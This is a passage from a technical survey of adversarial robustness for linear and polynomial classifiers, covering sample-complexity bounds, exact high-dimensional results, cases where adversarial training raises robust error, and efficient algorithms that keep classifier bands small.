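The bound accounts for both sampling error and smoothing. The difference between the sample and the distribution is of order √(d log n / n) simultaneously for all separators. Smoothing matters only for examples whose signed margin is close to ε, so Dohmatob assumes that no short interval of signed margins has high probability for any separator. If the density of the signed margin M is at most c for every separator, an interval of half-width t has probability at most 2ct, and h can be slightly smaller than √(d log n / n). The assumption does not require the classes to be Gaussian or separated.

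The guarantee applies to the exact minimizer of a non-convex loss, but the algorithm is only sure to reach a point where the gradient is zero. Increasing h makes the optimization easier but increases the statistical error. In experiments with d = 20 and up to 10,000 examples, Dohmatob found that the points the algorithm reached were also global minima.

A further experiment used two Gaussian classes in the plane, with standard deviations 1 and 0.1. A sigmoid loss with h fixed at 1 did not approach the optimal robust error, while a shrinking bandwidth did. Abandoning convexity is not enough if the smoothing stays wide. (By the shift argument, adversarial logistic regression would also have succeeded on this problem.)

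### How many examples a learner needs

For two equally common Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues obtain a much faster rate than √(d/n). They estimate μ by the average of yᵢxᵢ, estimate Σ by the sample covariance, and insert both estimates into the formula for the optimal weights. With the optimal robust error written as Φ(−α), as before, the excess robust error of their separator is at most of order

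α e^(−α²/2) d/n,

provided α is not close to zero. The errors in the estimated mean and covariance are of order √(d/n), but the robust error is at its minimum at the true weights, so small errors in the weights raise it only by about their square.

No method can do much better. Dan and colleagues show that a classifier's excess robust error is at least its excess natural error on the shifted classes. A robust learner whose excess error shrank faster would therefore contradict the known lower bound on excess error in ordinary Gaussian classification, which is of order e^(−α²/2) d/(αn) at the same α.

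In a 50-dimensional simulation with an ℓ∞ adversary, they compared their method with an earlier one by Schmidt and colleagues, which uses the estimated mean itself as the weight vector. The earlier method's excess levelled off above zero as n grew to 12,800, because its weights converge to the Bayes weights, which were not the robust optimum.

An adversary lowers α, so the excess error falls more slowly in absolute terms as n grows. In the earlier example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates, α falls from 2.83 to 1.80 at ε = 0.2. Reaching a given excess error then takes about e^((8 − 3.24)/2) ≈ 11 times as many examples, ignoring the factors of α outside the exponential. However, the optimal robust error also scales roughly as e^(−α²/2), so the ratio of excess to optimal error is about d/n with or without an adversary, again up to powers of α. Learning robustly is harder here mainly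 because the minimum robust error is higher than the minimum standard error.

#### Separated classes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study distributions on which some linear separator has zero robust error. They measure the difficulty of ordinary learning by ρ, the ℓ2 diameter of the data divided by its ℓ2 margin. Trained on n examples, the maximum-margin separator has an expected natural error of at most order ρ²/n in any dimension d. But for every learning method, every ℓp norm with p > 1 and every n, they construct a distribution with ρ bounded by a constant on which the method's expected robust error is at least of order d/n.

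The difference arises when the classes are only just far enough apart. Any hyperplane in the gap classifies unperturbed inputs correctly, but there may be only one whose entire band contains no data. To find that hyperplane, the learner needs examples near the edges of the gap, since examples deep inside a class are compatible with many different tilts.

The published proof uses a geometric construction, but a rough count explains the factor of d. Suppose there are d small regions at the edges of the gap, each with probability 1/n, and an example from each region reveals the correct tilt in a different direction. A sample of n examples misses any given region with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37. The learner must then guess that tilt, and a wrong guess puts the region in the band. If half the guesses are wrong, the expected robust error is about 0.18d/n, while the natural error can remain zero.

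If the classes are further apart than the adversary requires, the dependence on dimension can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine the perceptron with adversarial training. Their algorithm starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples once. For each example, it finds the worst perturbed input z and adds yz to w if the current weights misclassify z. The resulting expected robust error is at most of order ρ_ε²/n.

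Surrounding every data point with its ε-ball enlarges the classes, and ρ_ε is the ℓ2 diameter of the enlarged classes divided by the ℓ2 margin that remains between them. If the data has ℓ2 diameter 10 and margin 1, then ρ² = 100. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.5, so ρ_ε² is at most (11/0.5)² = 484. At ε = 0.9 the remaining margin is 0.1, and ρ_ε² is at most (11.8/0.1)² ≈ 13,900. The guarantee becomes useless as ε approaches the margin, where the lower bound of order d/n applies.

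The table compares the rates for d = 100 and an excess robust error of 0.01. It sets all constants to 1 and ignores logarithms and powers of α, so the numbers show only how strongly the assumptions affect the rates.

| Assumption about the data | Order of the excess | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, α = 1.8 | e^(−α²/2) d/n | 2,000 |
| Some separator has robust error 0, with no room to spare | at least d/n for the worst distribution | 10,000 |
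| Room to spare, with ρ_ε = 22 | ρ_ε²/n | 48,400 |
| No short interval of margins holds much probability | √(d/n) | 1,000,000 |

The third row has the weaker guarantee at d = 100, but its figure of 48,400 would be the same if d were a million. The last row requires so many examples because its assumptions allow labels to be uncertain near the best hyperplane. Under assumptions that weak, √(d/n) is the best possible rate even without an adversary.

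### Exact results when n and d grow together

These rates leave constants unspecified and give little information when n is only a few times d. Tanner and colleagues instead calculate the limiting errors of adversarial training as n and d grow with a fixed ratio n/d. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the labels come from a noisy linear rule. The training and test adversaries each choose perturbations from an ellipsoid, and the learner adds a squared-norm penalty to the adversarial loss.

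In the limit, the robust error depends on two properties of the learned weights: their angle to the true weights, measured in the geometry of the data, and the half-width of the band relative to the spread of the data across the hyperplane. Tanner and colleagues find both quantities by solving a system of eight equations instead of a d-dimensional optimization. The predictions agree well with simulations at d = 1,000.

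If all features have the same variance and are equally easy to attack, the robust errors with and without adversarial training differ by at most a constant times d/n, so the difference vanishes as data accumulates. This is consistent with the geometry of the band, since every hyperplane through the origin has the same band mass for such inputs. The most robust separator is therefore the one closest in angle to the true weights, and ordinary training also finds it.

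When two groups of features are equally informative but not equally robust, the choice of training adversary matters even in the limit of large n/d. Protecting the fragile group more strongly raises the natural error and lowers the boundary error. This reduces the robust error if the test adversary is weak enough, but may not if it is stronger. Protecting all features equally worked well in experiments, because an equal attack already does more damage to the fragile features and leads the learner to rely on them less.

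The direction of the attack also determines whether there is a trade-off between boundary error and accuracy. When the attack mainly targeted directions orthogonal to the true weights, a large enough training radius reduced the boundary error to zero without lowering accuracy. When it targeted the direction of the true weights, the robust error was lowest at an intermediate training radius, which a practitioner would have to find by testing several radii on held-out data.

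### When adversarial training raises the robust error

Clarysse and colleagues found a setting in which every increase in the training radius makes the learned separator less robust. The first coordinate of each input is yr/2, so its sign is the label. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by at most ε < r/2, so it cannot change the true label, and the separator w = (1, 0, …, 0) has zero robust error.

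The learner has fewer than d − 1 examples. With so many dimensions, some direction in the noise happens to separate the training examples as well. Let G be the largest margin that the noise coordinates alone can achieve on the sample. Split the learned unit vector into a weight w₁ on the signal and a part of length v on the noise. With training radius ε_tr < r/2, adversarial training maximizes

w₁(r/2 − ε_tr) + vG.

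The solution has w₁/v = (r/2 − ε_tr)/G. Training against the attack thus reduces the apparent value of the signal and leaves the apparent value of the noise unchanged, so the separator relies more on noise that will not help on new inputs. On a new input, the noise part of the score is random with standard deviation σv, and the robust error at test radius ε is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε_tr) / (σG) ),

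which rises with ε_tr.

Clarysse and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,000, r = 12 and n = 50. For σ = 1, the standard high-dimensional formula for the largest margin of random points gives G ≈ 4.36. With a test radius of 4.5, the error formula then yields:

| Training radius | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.084 |
| 4.5 | 0.019 | 0.303 |

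Training against the same attack used at test time raises the robust error from 2% to 30%. Clarysse and colleagues describe the effect as an extreme trade-off, in which the natural error grows by more than the share of attackable inputs shrinks. In this calculation, however, the share of attackable inputs also grows, from 2% to 30%, so the separator loses accuracy without becoming harder to attack.

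The result extends to small ℓ1 attacks, because the worst ℓ1 perturbation also puts its whole budget into the signal coordinate. It does not extend to ℓ2 attacks below the training margin, where, as the margin calculation showed, adversarial training would leave the separator unchanged. The result also depends on having few examples. In simulations with d = 10,000, the damage first grew as n fell relative to d, then shrank once ordinary training also failed to find the signal.

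The same pattern appeared in neural networks trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, under an attack that changes the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when the sample was small and a lower one when it was large. Even at the smallest sample size, the ordinarily trained networks had learned the task, with a natural error below 10%. An attack that places black 2-by-2 masks on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results.

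### Accurate polynomials with wide bands

Having enough examples does not guarantee that a computer can find a good separator in reasonable time. Suppose a learner assumes nothing about the labels and wants a natural error of at most opt + ξ, where opt is the smallest natural error of any halfspace. For Gaussian inputs, the fastest known method fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts +1 where the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The degree has to be about 1/ξ², and a polynomial of degree k in d variables has roughly d^k coefficients, so the method takes time and examples of order

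d^Õ(1/ξ²),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. A lower bound for a broad family of algorithms nearly matches this. Lange and Vasilyan report that methods which output an actual halfspace need d^O(1/ξ⁴) for Gaussian inputs. For general log-concave inputs with light tails, every known method of that kind takes time exponential in d.

Polynomial rules can have much wider bands than halfspaces, as the product of coordinates did earlier, even when they are almost as accurate. For example, suppose we reverse the predictions of the halfspace x₁ > 0 in 51 slabs, each 0.001 wide and centred at x₂ = −2.5, −2.4, …, 2.5. A polynomial of degree 103 produces these predictions, and it disagrees with the halfspace on only 1% of standard normal inputs. But every point with |x₂| ≤ 2.55 is within 0.05 of a slab, so at ε = 0.05 the polynomial's ℓ2 band holds 99% of the inputs, while the halfspace's holds 4%.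 Controlling only the natural error therefore does not rule out such slabs.

Lange and Vasilyan remove them in three steps:

1. They fit the polynomial under extra constraints that limit how often random noise changes its predictions. Few points may be isolated, meaning that random noise changes the prediction there most of the time. These constraints are convex, so the fit remains computable.
2. They convert the polynomial into labels. A random threshold would satisfy each requirement on average, but perhaps no single threshold satisfies all of them at once. A weighted mixture of four thresholds does. The algorithm cuts the space into four slices along a random direction and uses one threshold in each slice. More slices would add more boundaries, and so more band.
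3. They correct the labels locally. For each input, the algorithm estimates how often random noise changes the label and reverses the label if this happens too often. A point in one of the thin slabs is surrounded by points with the other label, so it takes their label.

The inputs must follow an isotropic log-concave distribution with subgaussian tails, under which a halfspace has band mass O(ε). The resulting classifier has natural error opt + O(ξ) and ℓ2 band mass O(ε + ξ). Learning it takes the same d^Õ(1/ξ²) time and sample size as ordinary polynomial regression. Its robust error is at most its natural error plus its band mass, which is opt + O(ε + ξ).

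The guarantee allows a constant multiple of ε on top of opt. The bands of different separators differ by amounts of that size, so the guarantee does not identify the most robust halfspace. The running time is also far from practical, since d = 100 and ξ = 0.1 give 100¹⁰⁰ steps if the exponent is taken as 1/ξ².

Under a standard conjecture about randomized computation, the structure of the output also allows a variant of the method to provide an efficient robustness test for any input. The test always rejects if some perturbation of size ε changes the prediction, and for a classifier that the method produced, it accepts all but an O(ε + ξ) fraction of inputs. A user can therefore check robustness without trusting whoever trained the classifier, but must still trust them about the natural error.

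### Beyond halfspaces

The local correction can fail on classifiers more complicated than a halfspace. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 only in a strip between two parallel hyperplanes ε/100 apart. Its band mass is of order ε, like a halfspace's, but random noise on the scale of ε almost always moves a point out of the strip. The correction step would therefore relabel the strip as −1 and return a constant classifier.

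In November 2026, Lange and colleagues replaced this step with a method that works for any class of classifiers whose ℓ2 band mass is at most Kε at every radius ε. A natural starting point is a polynomial P that fits the labels and varies little, on average, within the ε-ball around each input. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the threshold is chosen at random between them, a ball can contain both predictions only if the threshold falls between the lowest and highest values of P there, so a small average range means a small band. But maximizing a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard.

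Their solution is to fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, which plays the role of a distance. Q(x, 0) should match the label, while Q(x, ε) and Q(x, −ε) should bound the values that Q(·, 0) takes within distance ε of x. The bounds follow if

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

everywhere. Move from (x, ε) towards a point at distance ε from x, lowering a by one unit for each unit of distance travelled. The condition implies that Q never rises along the way, so its value on arrival at a = 0 is at most Q(x, ε). The lower bound works in the same way. The condition is convex, so the learner can penalize violations while fitting Q, although the training labels carry no direct information about distances. A small average violation is enough after some smoothing.

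For standard normal inputs, the final classifier has band mass O(Kε) and natural error at most opt_K + ξ, where opt_K is the smallest natural error of any classifier in the class. The running time is

d^Õ(K²/ξ² + K⁴ε²/ξ⁴).

When Kε is at most of order ξ, the first term dominates and the running time nearly matches a lower bound for learning the same class without a robustness requirement. In general, the running time is at most d^Õ(K²/ξ⁴). Setting ξ = Kε gives a robust error of opt_K + O(Kε) in time d^Õ(1/ε²).

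| Class of classifiers | K, up to a constant | Running time for any ε |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | 1 | d^Õ(1/ξ⁴) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | d^Õ(log m/ξ⁴) |
| Axis-aligned boxes | √(log d) | d^Õ(log d/ξ⁴) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | d^Õ(m²/ξ⁴) |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | d^Õ(√d/ξ⁴) |

For halfspaces, where K = 1, the new method also improves the band mass from O(ε + ξ) to O(ε), but only for Gaussian inputs, whereas the 2025 method covers a wider range of log-concave distributions. Lange and colleagues show that their theorem extends to strongly log-concave inputs if an assumption about polynomial approximation holds. They also describe a different approach, testable sanitization, which takes an existing classifier and either rejects it or returns a similar one with a small band. It needs no assumption about the input distribution, but it guarantees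 a radius about √d times smaller.
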